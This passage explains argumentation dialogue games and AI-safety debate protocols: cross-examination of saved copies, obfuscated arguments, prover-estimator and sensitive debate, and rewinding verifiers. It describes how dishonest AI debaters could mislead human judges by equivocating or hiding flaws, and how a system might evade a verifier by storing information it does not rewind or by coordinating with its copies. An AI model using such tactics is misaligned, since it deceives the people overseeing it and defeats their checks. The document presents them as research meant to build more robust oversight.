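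O sometimes has to return to an earlier statement to expose the contradiction. Suppose that John says an object is red and Mary says it is blue, and that their reports are equally strong. P argues that it is white because most objects in the shop are, which is a weaker argument that both reports defeat. P claims that this argument is in, and O asks why John's report is out. P answers that Mary's report is in. O then returns to P's opening claim and points out that Mary's report also attacks the argument for white, so her report must be out too. P is now committed to Mary's report being both in and out.

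### Why one won game is enough

The main theorem is that an argument belongs to a preferred extension exactly when there is a game about it that P wins. One such game is enough, even if P could have lost by answering differently.

A game that P wins gives a complete description of a position that meets the three conditions for being reasonable. No argument is both in and out, because O would then have won. Every attacker of an argument that is in must be out, because O would otherwise still have a question to ask. Every argument that is out has an attacker that is in, because P answered each question.

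Conversely, suppose an admissible set contains P's argument. P can then answer every question with a member of the set, because the set attacks all its attackers. O can name only arguments that attack the set, and none of these belongs to it, so the players never call the same argument both in and out. There are finitely many arguments and O may not repeat itself, so O eventually runs out of questions and P can win however O plays.

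P can still lose a defensible claim by choosing the wrong answer. Caminada and colleagues show this with a diagram of six arguments, which we can fill in with a dispute about Paul's car:

- drive: a friend told Paul that he may drive into the city centre, so he may.
- filter: the car has no exhaust filter, so he may not.
- tax: he has paid no road tax, so he may not.
- electric: the car is electric, so the rule about filters does not apply to it.
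- suspended: the city has suspended the rule about filters this month.
- petrol: the car has its original petrol engine from 1955, and such cars are exempt from road tax.

The friend's word is too weak to defeat either objection. Both "electric" and "suspended" answer the objection about the filter, but only "petrol" answers the one about tax. The car cannot be both electric and petrol-driven, so the "electric" and "petrol" arguments attack each other.

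| Turn | An unwise defence | A better defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: in(drive) | P: in(drive) |
| 2 | O: out(filter) | O: out(filter) |
| 3 | P: in(electric) | P: in(suspended) |
| 4 | O: out(petrol) | O: out(tax) |
| 5 | P: in(electric) | P: in(petrol) |
| 6 | O: out(tax) | O: out(electric) |
| 7 | P: in(petrol), and O wins | P: in(petrol), and P wins |

In the left-hand game, P has given two excuses that cannot both be true. This discredits P's defence but does not show that Paul is not allowed to drive into the centre, since the right-hand game provides a consistent defence. A single win by P therefore shows that the claim is defensible, while a single win by O may just mean that P answered badly.

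O, by contrast, does not need to play well. If no reasonable position contains P's claim, P cannot win any game about it, so O can ask about the attackers in any order and still win. The relevance problem also disappears, because every question the rules allow concerns an attacker of something P has accepted, and P needs an answer to it to have a reasonable position. O therefore does not need to disclose a plan to a judge.

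Finding the right defence is the difficult part of the game. Deciding whether any admissible set contains a given argument is NP-complete. We can check a proposed defence quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly when there are many arguments.

Caminada and colleagues also ask how P can win in as few moves as possible, so that a person discussing a claim with a computer answers no more questions than necessary. If P chooses an admissible set with the smallest possible number of attackers, n, the game takes 2n + 1 moves. The better defence of Paul's car has three attackers (filter, tax and electric), so the game takes seven moves. Computing the minimum length is as hard as MAX-SAT, the problem of finding how many of a list of logical conditions can hold at once. Even checking that a given defence is the shortest is hard in general, because it requires ruling out all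 the shorter ones.

### Letting O change the subject

In the game so far, O may ask only about attackers of arguments P has accepted. Caminada and Yining Wu added a move that lets O ask about any argument neither player has mentioned. P must say whether the argument is in or out, and if P says it is out, P must accept one of its attackers. Caminada and colleagues compare this to a television interview in which a politician has defended nationalising the banks, and the interviewer suddenly asks about abortion.

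This game corresponds to stable semantics, which allows only positions that accept or reject every argument. Suppose P has successfully defended John's report about the red object, and O asks about Ann. If P accepts her testimony, P loses as before. If P rejects it, P has to accept Ben's and therefore reject Carl's. But the only ground for rejecting Carl's testimony is that Ann's is accepted, and P has just rejected it.

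P now loses the dispute about the object because of three unrelated witnesses, and would lose every other dispute in which O could bring them up. The original game lets P say that it does not know whom to believe, which seems more reasonable. A contradiction about Ann, Ben and Carl is no evidence about the colour of an object, though a cross-examiner may want to change the subject to test whether a witness is generally reliable.

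### What P's victory does not show

The original Socratic game also favors P when two equally strong arguments conflict. Suppose the only arguments are John's report that the object is red and Mary's equally strong report that it is blue. P says that John's report is in. O asks why Mary's is out. P answers that John's is in, and O has no further question. P wins in three moves, and could have won in the same way by defending Mary's report.

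This shows that a person can consistently believe John, not that anyone else should. Caminada and colleagues also describe a stricter, two-stage version, which corresponds to what they call ideal semantics. After P wins, the players start a new game in which they try to defend one of the arguments P rejected. If they succeed, as with Mary's report, P's position fails the test.

The generous version causes particular trouble for S-arguments. Suppose the diagram includes O's whole objection to the tax relief as a single argument, which assumes the tax relief and derives its denial. If all the rules are equally strong, this objection and P's argument defeat each other. P can then dismiss the objection by repeating the claim. P says that the tax relief is in, O replies that the objection must then be out, and P answers that it is out because the tax relief is in.

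P cannot do this when the S-argument ends in an undercutter. For example, O's reply to the warning about football riots defeats P's argument without being defeated by it. P cannot answer the question of why that reply is out, so O wins.

### The grounded game

In the Socratic game, P only has to show that it is reasonable to accept an argument. Under grounded semantics, P has to convince a sceptical but rational opponent that every reasonable person must accept it. For this purpose, a reasonable position must also meet a condition on abstaining: a person may suspend judgement on an argument only if there are insufficient grounds both for accepting it and for rejecting it.

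Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, give a game for grounded semantics with the moves "claim", "why", "because" and "concede". P claims that an argument is in, and O questions one label at a time. To explain why an argument is in, P has to say that all its attackers are out. To explain why an argument is out, P has to name one attacker that is in. O is as sceptical as possible and concedes a label only when it follows from the labels O has already conceded.

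The chain about the red object now takes eight moves, and both players have a commitment store.

| Move | P's store | O's store |
|---|---|---|
| P: claim in(A) | in(A) | empty |
| O: why in(A) | in(A) | empty |
| P: because out(B) | in(A), out(B) | empty |
| O: why out(B) | in(A), out(B) | empty |
| P: because in(C) | in(A), out(B), in(C) | empty |
| O: concede in(C) | in(A), out(B), in(C) | in(C) |
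| O: concede out(B) | in(A), out(B), in(C) | in(C), out(B) |
| O: concede in(A) | in(A), out(B), in(C) | in(C), out(B), in(A) |

O must concede C at once because C has no attackers and so needs no further reason. The other two concessions follow from this one. At this point in the Socratic game, O had only run out of questions, whereas here O has accepted that the object is red.

P may not give as a reason anything that it has already put forward and O has not yet accepted. This rule decides the dispute between John and Mary. P claims that John's report is in, and gives as its reason that Mary's is out. When O asks why Mary's is out, P cannot answer that John's report is in, because O has not accepted that claim. P has no other legal reply, and O wins because it has not conceded the claim.

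O wins this game because P has failed to convince it, even though O has exposed no contradiction. The same happens in the dispute between the three witnesses. P would eventually have to say that Ann's testimony is out, but the rules do not let P contradict its own store, so P has no legal move left. Grounded semantics therefore suits disputes where P has to establish a claim, whereas the Socratic game suits those where O has undertaken to show that P's position is untenable.

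Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* explains the difference by the sets of arguments behind the two games. An argument in an admissible set may defend itself, but in a strongly admissible set other members must defend it without relying on it for their own defence. John's report alone is admissible because it attacks its only attacker, but it is not strongly admissible. Grounded semantics accepts exactly the arguments that belong to a strongly admissible set.

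The version by Caminada and Podlaszewski also improves on the older grounded game, in which the players exchange whole arguments and O replies to each with only one attacker. A single game may therefore leave the other attackers unexamined, so P has to show that it could have won against all of them. In the newer game, O can ask about every attacker in turn, so P needs to win only one game against the sceptical opponent.

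The commitment stores keep the game from taking too long. Suppose a claim has three attackers, and the same argument answers all of them. Once O has conceded that argument while discussing one attacker, O must also concede that the other two are out, so P does not have to repeat the defence. The number of moves grows only in proportion to the number of arguments, whereas the number of games P would have to be able to win in the older version can grow exponentially.

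Caminada wants people to be able to question a computer's advice in this way. In his example, a system recommends a medicine to a doctor, who objects that the patient is diabetic and might suffer side effects. The system replies that recent studies found the side effects to be minor. A doctor could follow such an exchange more easily than a mathematical definition of grounded semantics, but would probably not finish one with an exponential number of objections.

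### What the complete games leave out

These games satisfy the requirements for a protocol by fixing the arguments and attacks in advance, but people who argue about a tax relief think of new arguments as they go along and disagree about whether a consequence follows. In the Socratic game, P can still use an exception, such as Suzy's absence, but only if it is already in the diagram as an argument. A player who had not thought of France and Germany before the game could not add them partway through.

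Caminada and colleagues say that a complete formal model of Socratic dialogue is outside the scope of their paper. A designer could still borrow some of their rules for a but-then game, for example by barring P from defending an exception with a statement that O has not accepted. But the proof that their game ends requires a finite number of arguments, so a game with open-ended reasoning would need some other limit, such as a fixed number of questions.

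### Examination dialogues

In *Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues* (2005), Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon added "examination" to Walton and Krabbe's six types of dialogue. Teachers use examination dialogues to find out whether students understand a subject, and debaters use them to expose inconsistencies in an opponent's position. Examination seems a better category for Socratic questioning than information seeking, since an examiner may already know the answers.

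Dunne and colleagues point out that the inconsistencies in real debates are often subtler than an elementary logical mistake, because they lie in the opponent's values. They therefore model the dialogue with value-based argument frameworks, in which each argument promotes a value, such as privacy or security. An attack fails for anyone who ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's, so two people can know the same arguments and reasonably accept different ones.

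Suppose a politician opposes identity cards because they invade people's privacy, and dismisses the argument that they would help the police catch terrorists. The same politician supports tapping telephones because it helps the police catch terrorists, and dismisses the argument that it invades people's privacy. The two opinions do not contradict each other, but no single ranking of privacy and security supports both, because the politician has ranked privacy higher in the first case and security higher in the second.

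To expose this, the examiner has to ask questions that the politician cannot answer without revealing a preference. Asking whether terrorism is bad would be useless, since people with either ranking would say yes. Dunne and colleagues therefore discuss how to select arguments as an algorithmic problem. A later paper, *Asking the Right Question* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2008), describes the aim of an examination as finding out people's reasons for their beliefs, rather than the beliefs themselves. In the example, the politician's opinions on identity cards and telephone tapping may be public knowledge, and the examiner needs the reasons to show that they conflict.

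The politician might answer that the cases differ, because the police tap only the telephones of suspects, whereas everybody would have to carry a card. This resembles an exception to a defeasible rule: privacy normally comes before security, but not when there are grounds for suspicion. Under a model that gives each person one fixed ranking of values, the two opinions would be inconsistent, although many people would find the distinction reasonable. The examiner would then have to ask whether the politician applies the same distinction in other cases.

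## Cross-examination in debate between AI systems

Some AI researchers have proposed a much looser contest, in which two AI systems argue in ordinary language and a human judge decides which has the better case. They hope this will let people check answers they could not have worked out themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the simplest version. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In training, the systems earn a reward for winning. After training, users can take an answer without holding the debate.

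The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose anything false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large piece of software. P has written the code, and O claims that one function returns a wrong value. P traces the function step by step. O objects to a step that calls a library, and P cites the library's documentation. O replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to check the version number, not the whole program. Like the "because" dialogues, this debate works backwards from a claim to the reasons for it.

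Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model, a judge with limited computing power can use a debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomically long time to solve. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that the honest one can always find the false step in its opponent's argument.

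They also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) dropped this rule from their experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, partly because a judge cannot always tell whether a debater has lied. A contradiction is easier to recognise, since the judge can compare two statements without knowing which is true. Cross-examination can expose such contradictions.

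### A debater who shifts the meaning of a term

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The dishonest debaters often avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore structured the debate so that each side listed its claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with a single claim and objection. But dishonest debaters could still use an ambiguous term in one round and choose its meaning in a later one.

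For example, suppose P argues that households will have more money to spend next year:

1. Taxes will go down next year.
2. If taxes go down, households will have more money to spend.

The government plans to lower the tax rate from 20% to 19% and cut the tax-free allowance from £10,000 to £8,000. A household that earns £30,000 will pay £4,180 next year, up from £4,000 now, even though the rate is lower. If O challenges the first step, P can say that it meant the rate, and if O challenges the second, P can say that it meant the bill. Each step is true on one reading, but no single reading makes both true.

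Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to save a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The other debater can question this copy later, and the copy does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. Here O asks the copy whether "taxes" means the rate or the bill:

- If the copy says the rate, O challenges the second step.
- If the copy says the bill, O challenges the first step.
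- If P later gives a different meaning in the main debate, O quotes both answers to the judge.

P can therefore either keep to one meaning and lose on the step that this meaning makes false, or change the meaning and be caught. Questioning P itself would work less well, because by then P knows which step is under attack and can choose its answer to suit.

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so Barnes and Christiano suggested two substitutes. In one, debaters who get an unexpected answer may return to the point where the term first came up and choose their moves again. In the other, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers the question, which gives debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they mean.

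The rule also extends the theoretical result from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions have exponentially long proofs. Roughly, copies that cannot coordinate have to answer as if they were reading from the same fixed text. The debaters can then test parts of a proof that is too long for the judge to read.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use a similar idea without a second debater. A verifier asks an AI system about one small part of a long computation, restores the system to an earlier state, and asks about another part. The system cannot fit its second answer to the first question, because it has no memory of that question. They prove that even a system with unlimited computing power has at most a one-in-three chance of getting a wrong result past the verifier, and repeating the test lowers that chance.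 The proof covers only computations whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of their human judgements or database look-ups were different.

The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere the verifier does not rewind. Cross-examination presumably has the same weakness, since a debater that could pass messages to its saved copies could keep their answers consistent.

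### Cross-examination and commitment stores

Barnes and Christiano do not describe their rule in terms of commitment stores, so the comparison in this table is an interpretation.

| | But-then dialogue | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| What the players record | each party's current commitments | the copy's answers, which O can quote to the judge |
| Who answers | P, who knows everything said so far | a copy of P that does not know how the debate continued |
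| Who decides that a consequence follows | P, by conceding it or pleading an exception | the judge |
| How P can plead an exception | with an undercutter | by disputing whether the claims support the conclusion |
| Whether P can withdraw an answer | depends on the game's rules for retraction | no, since O can go on quoting it |

A commitment store would not have exposed P's trick with the taxes. In a formal game, tr stands for one fixed statement, and the players are assumed to agree on what it means. The store would look the same whether P meant a lower rate or a lower bill. A formal game can handle the rest of the argument, with separate symbols for the two meanings, only after cross-examination has put P's meaning on record.

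In one respect the two methods are alike. When O quotes the copy, O takes on only a nested commitment about what P holds.

But-then dialogues and debates differ more in how a consequence comes to count against P. Two quoted answers rarely contradict each other word for word, so someone has to notice that a lower rate is not the same as a lower bill. In a but-then dialogue, P can respond to each such step before it enters P's store, whereas in a debate the decision belongs to a judge who may know much less about the subject than either debater.

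Barnes and Christiano's rules leave some room for exceptions. Each round includes the additional question of which answer is better, given the claims made in that round. They added this question to deal with debaters who make true statements that are misleading together. An honest debater could also use it to argue that a general rule does not apply to the present case.

The debaters can also state probabilities instead of claiming certainty, which requires a different way of scoring. Suppose an honest debater gives a statement a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the judge rewarded whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a score that penalises overconfidence so heavily in the 2% of cases where the statement is false that the honest estimate scores better on average.

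Judges need to allow for exceptions because honest debaters can contradict themselves too, as P did about Anna, the student without a job. Two copies of an honest debater may also answer a borderline question differently, because language models usually generate text partly at random. An opponent who asks enough questions will probably find such a mismatch. A judge should therefore check whether a mismatch affects the disputed claim, rather than treat every mismatch as a lie.

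The rules on withdrawal also differ. Krabbe's rules specify when the answering party may take something back, while the version for human debaters lets the questioner go back and choose again after a surprising answer. This seems fair, because the questioner assumed the other side meant something else when choosing which step to attack.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps only if the opponent knows what to ask. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument that must contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

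Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but do not reveal which ones. P claims that it has no smaller factors, on the grounds that there are none below a certain number X and none above it. O knows that one of these two reasons must be false, but not which, because knowing that would be a large step towards factoring the number. O picks one at random to challenge, P splits that range in two as well, and so on. Questioning a copy of P would not help O, because P has been consistent from the start.

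Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would defeat debate, because O could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. But they believe they can construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments look much more like honest ones.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. P chooses a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and the material conditional A ⊃ F. Exactly one of the two is false. If A is true, the conditional is false, because F is false. If A is false, the conditional is automatically true. P can then split each of these statements in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of which is false, so an opponent who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of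 finding it.

As in the preface paradox, a contradiction among so many statements is very weak evidence against any one of them. O can show that P's statements about RSA-2048 cannot all be true, but this hardly discredits the one the judge is looking at.

The judge cannot solve the problem by rejecting every long argument that an opponent says must contain a mistake, because dishonest debaters can say this about sound arguments too. Barnes and Christiano laid out parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument written down. Where the arguments reached their end points, the two sides' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a point to favour the honest side.

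They concluded that debate can establish an argument only if the argument is small enough to check or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. Researchers have tried both approaches in later protocols.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by not using recursion. The debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with realistic computing power can then always win, because the other side cannot hide a flaw in an unstated part of the argument.

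This takes a lot of writing. In the software example, P would have to document how and why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of an argument a person can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version another AI system can judge is quite short. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the original problem.

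### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's task. P is the prover and O the estimator.

1. P divides its claim into subclaims.
2. O states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. P picks one subclaim and says whether O's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. P divides this subclaim in turn, and O gives new estimates. P earns points if they show that O's earlier estimate was wrong in the direction P named.
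5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of O's new estimates.

O no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose P presents ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. O gives each a 90% chance of being true. To earn points, P has to identify an estimate that is badly wrong, but P will probably pick a true subclaim, for which O's estimate is off by only 0.1. If P does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The protocol also reverses the roles in Socratic questioning, because the doubter now has to stay consistent from one round to the next.

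An honest P could lose under these rules if O assigned many true subclaims probabilities that were slightly too low. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing.

For instance, suppose P claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and that 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. The easiest way to do this is to pick the 17 at random, which gives each of the 66 a 17/66 chance of being wrong, or about 26%. The argument is therefore ρ-stable for ρ of about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, one error would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

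We can apply the same measure to but-then arguments. The path from the tax relief to its denial has three steps, all of which have to hold, so ρ is 3. If each step fails 10% of the time, the whole path may fail up to 30% of the time. In Caminada's system, the same path would be as strong as its weakest step. A path of 100 steps would have a ρ of 100, and prover-estimator debate would be of little use for it.

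The main theorem has two parts, for a debate of d rounds:

- **Completeness:** if P can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, P can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever O does.
- **Soundness:** whatever strategy P adopts, O has a reply that limits P's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions that P answers correctly.

O needs more computing power than P for this reply, by a factor that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The value of 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims but over a billion for ten, so P has to keep the number of subclaims small.

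A second theorem shows that if training leads P to its best strategy against an O that responds as well as it can, P answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The theorem makes the demanding assumption that answerability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 1%, P would be right more than 95% of the time, but each condition could fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million.

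The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the revised version of July 2026 uses the definition given here.

If P has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects that argument even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters could handle mathematical claims separately, with proofs that a computer can check, because a single wrong step can invalidate a proof. This seems sensible, although many legal and practical arguments also depend on a single fact.

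### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor protocol that makes O's task simpler still. P again divides the claim and says which subclaims are true. O can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case P loses, or pick one subclaim for the next round.

O does not need to know where the lie is. In the drug example, if the claim about the majority is false, at least 17 of the 66 studies that P cites do not support the drug. O picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 26% chance of choosing a false subclaim. For other kinds of argument, O can calculate how often to pick each subclaim so that the chance is at least 1/ρ.

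Over d rounds, the chance of following a false claim all the way down to the human judge is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this bound is 1 in 1,024, so O would need to repeat the debate a few thousand times to be fairly sure of catching P. That is still far fewer than the number of end points in an argument with 99 subclaims at each of five levels, which is about 9.5 billion.

Li and colleagues improve on the earlier guarantee. Theirs holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the right reply for O may depend in a complicated way on P's strategy.

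They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's verdicts and no information about how they reach them. Any such protocol needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flawed subclaim reliably. Better questioning alone will therefore not solve the problem for arguments that depend on every step. Further progress would require assumptions about how human judgements relate to one another. A shared defeasible rule might be one such assumption, though the paper does not consider this.

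### Formal dialogue between people and language models

Few of these protocols borrow from the literature on dialogue games. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) do start from it in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*. They want people and language models to reason together about decisions with ethical consequences, under rules that generalise the games for Dung's semantics.

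In one example, an AI assistant offers a user beach holidays in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, cites an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant can take this reason into account in later decisions, and would not have learned it from the choice alone.

They argue that such conversations should be inquiries, not persuasion dialogues. In an inquiry, the parties are trying to find the best answer rather than to win, so they can build a single argument together and attack their own arguments.

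They still want to include the Socratic move of showing people their own contradictions. In another example, a user opposes abortion on the grounds that all humans have a right to life, but also supports the death penalty. When the model points out the conflict, the user revises the principle to exclude people who have taken a life. In the terms used for but-then, the user has made a strict rule defeasible by adding an exception. The contradiction leads the user to a more precise position but doesn't show which of the two opinions, if either, is wrong.

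Formal rules help by making clear what each party has to defend and by giving people a recognised way to plead an exception. For some games, researchers have also proved that the dialogue establishes a claim exactly when the information available to the parties justifies it. However, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues expect this result only if the participants are honest and put forward everything relevant that the rules allow. That assumption is reasonable for a holiday assistant that acts in the user's interests. But debate is meant for cases in which nobody knows whether the AI systems are honest, so a proof that assumes honesty cannot replace the theorems about dishonest debaters.

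The other difficulty is that people do not speak in rules and premises, and they leave out parts of their arguments for others to fill in. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list filling in these gaps among the problems still to solve. They report that language models can classify arguments by type but have trouble telling similar types apart and identifying which critical question an argument answers.

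A blogger who also awards grants is more pessimistic. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), he says he always turns down projects to improve debate by mapping arguments, because real debates almost never correspond to arguments that anyone could map. He is talking about people arguing on the Internet without agreed rules, whereas developers can train AI systems to follow a protocol. However, Barnes and Christiano's debaters agreed to rules and still exploited the vagueness of ordinary words.

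Looser rules are also possible. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) recommends borrowing from competitive human debate, which has several formats with detailed rules. A protocol could also leave most of the debate in ordinary language and formalise only the step in dispute. In the tax example, O would need only P's definition of "taxes", the rule that lower taxes leave households with more money, and a move that lets P plead an exception to that rule. The judge would still have to decide whether the formal version matches what P meant, but only for one sentence rather than the whole argument.

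## Experiments with language models that argue and keep commitments

A program that applies a dialogue game to a debate in ordinary language has to recognise the moves in what the debaters write and update their commitment stores. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents PERSUASIO, a system that uses language models for both tasks.

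### How PERSUASIO keeps the record

PERSUASIO follows Prakken's rules for persuasion dialogues. A turn may contain up to five sentences, and the system processes them one at a time:

1. A language model reads the sentence together with the two previous turns and labels it as one of six moves: claim, why, since (Caminada's "because"), concede, retract or question.
2. After a claim or a since move, the model checks whether the speaker's store already contains the statement or something similar. If not, the program adds it.
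3. After a concession, the model checks whether the speaker has accepted one of the opponent's commitments. If the speaker has accepted the opponent's opening claim, the debate ends.
4. After a retraction, the model identifies the commitments that the speaker has withdrawn, and the program removes them. The debate also ends if the speaker withdraws its own opening claim.

The check in step 2 prevents duplicates. PERSUASIO uses the model to check whether the new statement is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's commitments. A program that compared only the wording would store both "Taxes will fall" and "people will pay less to the government", because they have almost no words in common.

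Similar statements can still differ in ways that matter. A model might well judge "taxes will fall" and "the tax rate will fall" to be similar, but the dishonest debater in the earlier tax example relied on the difference between them. If the store kept only the first statement, it would not record the change in meaning.

Robinson and colleagues tested how accurately three models label moves in 60 sentences, ten for each of six moves. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on macro-F1, a measure that averages accuracy over the moves and has a maximum of 1. They often confused "why" with "question", but this has little effect on the commitment stores because neither move adds or removes a commitment.

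However, when the researchers left out both of these moves, the best model still scored only about 0.75, so it must also have mislabelled some moves that do change the stores. If it mistakes a retraction for a claim, for example, the speaker remains committed to a statement they have withdrawn. The paper gives no accuracy figures for matching statements or for the finished stores.

PERSUASIO has no but-then move, and the model is instructed to label attacks as claims. If O answered the prediction of tax relief with "But then there will be a budget deficit", the system would probably record O as committed to the claim that there will be a deficit, which is what Caminada wanted to avoid. O could avoid this commitment by phrasing the objection as a question.

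### Who won the debates

The researchers used PERSUASIO to run 192 debates about how far the British government should intervene in health care, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three models: GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model had three versions. One wrote its replies directly, one divided the work among several agents that drafted and selected sentences, and one also retrieved examples from earlier debates. Afterwards, 3,234 people compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

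These readers ranked all nine versions of the models above every student. In the ranking by debates won, however, a student came first and students took four of the next nine places. The version of GPT-4o that readers ranked first came thirteenth.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically. The claim that they sound persuasive has good support, but the claim about their logic depends on the definition of winning. A debater loses only by surrendering, and each model judges for itself whether it has surrendered. A model that never judges itself to have surrendered therefore cannot lose, however bad its arguments are. A debate with no result after 40 turns counts as a draw.

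The ranking by wins may therefore partly measure how readily each debater gave in. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they did not test whether the gap between the two rankings was larger than expected by chance. Prakken's labels "in" and "out" would help because they show which side is losing even if it never gives in.

The experiment also did not measure how often the models contradicted their own commitments, although each model was given both commitment stores before it replied and told to stay consistent with its own.

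### Finding contradictions by questioning

A questioner can use a model's commitments to test whether its answers are reliable. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen and colleagues proposed having one language model cross-examine another to detect factual errors. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) applies a similar idea to the explanations models give for their answers.

The procedure starts with a multiple-choice question, the model's answer and the model's explanation of it. A second model breaks the explanation into simple statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. From these statements it writes yes-or-no questions, along with the answers the first model should give if it is consistent. A checker then compares the first model's answers with those expected answers.

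Suppose a model outputs "A whale is a mammal because it feeds its young with milk." The questioner might then ask, "Do whales produce milk?", expecting a yes. This resembles a but-then move because the questioner relies on what the other party's position implies, without having to agree with it. If the model answered no, that would show only that its answer conflicts with its explanation, and the classification might still be correct.

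Questioning also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and finds that existing detection methods perform poorly on them. A second model can help, because different models seldom share such errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

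The study therefore passes one model's answers through another model and trains a classifier on the second model's internal activity. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) also compares models, but uses their written answers. It varies the original request, for instance by splitting it into smaller ones, and has a model check passages of the first response against the new responses.

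These results suggest a weakness in debates between two copies of the same model. If both copies share a false belief, neither has reason to challenge it, and cross-examining a saved copy would only produce the same false answer. An opponent built on a different model seems more likely to detect the error.

### What an answer does to a witness's case

A cross-examiner also needs to know what each answer commits the witness to. In one of the West Memphis Three trials of 1994, the defence called Richard Ofshe as an expert on coercive police questioning. The prosecutor asked him how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe replied that one court had rejected a line of testimony that would have depended on his, and began to explain that the issue was a certain theory. The admission harmed his credibility, but he worded it to limit the damage.

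Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) tested whether language models recognise such effects in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*. They collected 3,325 question-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American criminal cases, and three annotators labelled about 800 turns. The annotators judged whether each answer's commitment helped the witness's side, harmed it or was neutral, or whether the answer made no commitment that addressed the question. They also marked answers that were irrelevant, unclear, implausible or inconsistent with earlier ones.

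The labels produce a running score of benefits and penalties. In the simplest case, a helpful answer adds 1 to the benefits and a neutral one adds 0.5. A harmful answer adds 1 to the penalties and an empty one adds 0.5. An answer that contradicts an earlier one also adds all the benefits gained so far to the penalties. A witness who gives three helpful answers and then a harmful one has 3 points of benefit and 1 of penalty. If the harmful answer also contradicts an earlier one, the penalty rises to 4.

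This treats every contradiction alike, so a slip about a date would count against the witness as much as a contradiction about an alibi. Zheng and colleagues describe the numbers as somewhat arbitrary.

The next table shows how well the annotators agreed with one another and how well 12 models, on average, agreed with them. A value of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The first row uses a different statistic from the others, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

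| What they judged | Agreement among annotators | Agreement of models with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the commitment | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
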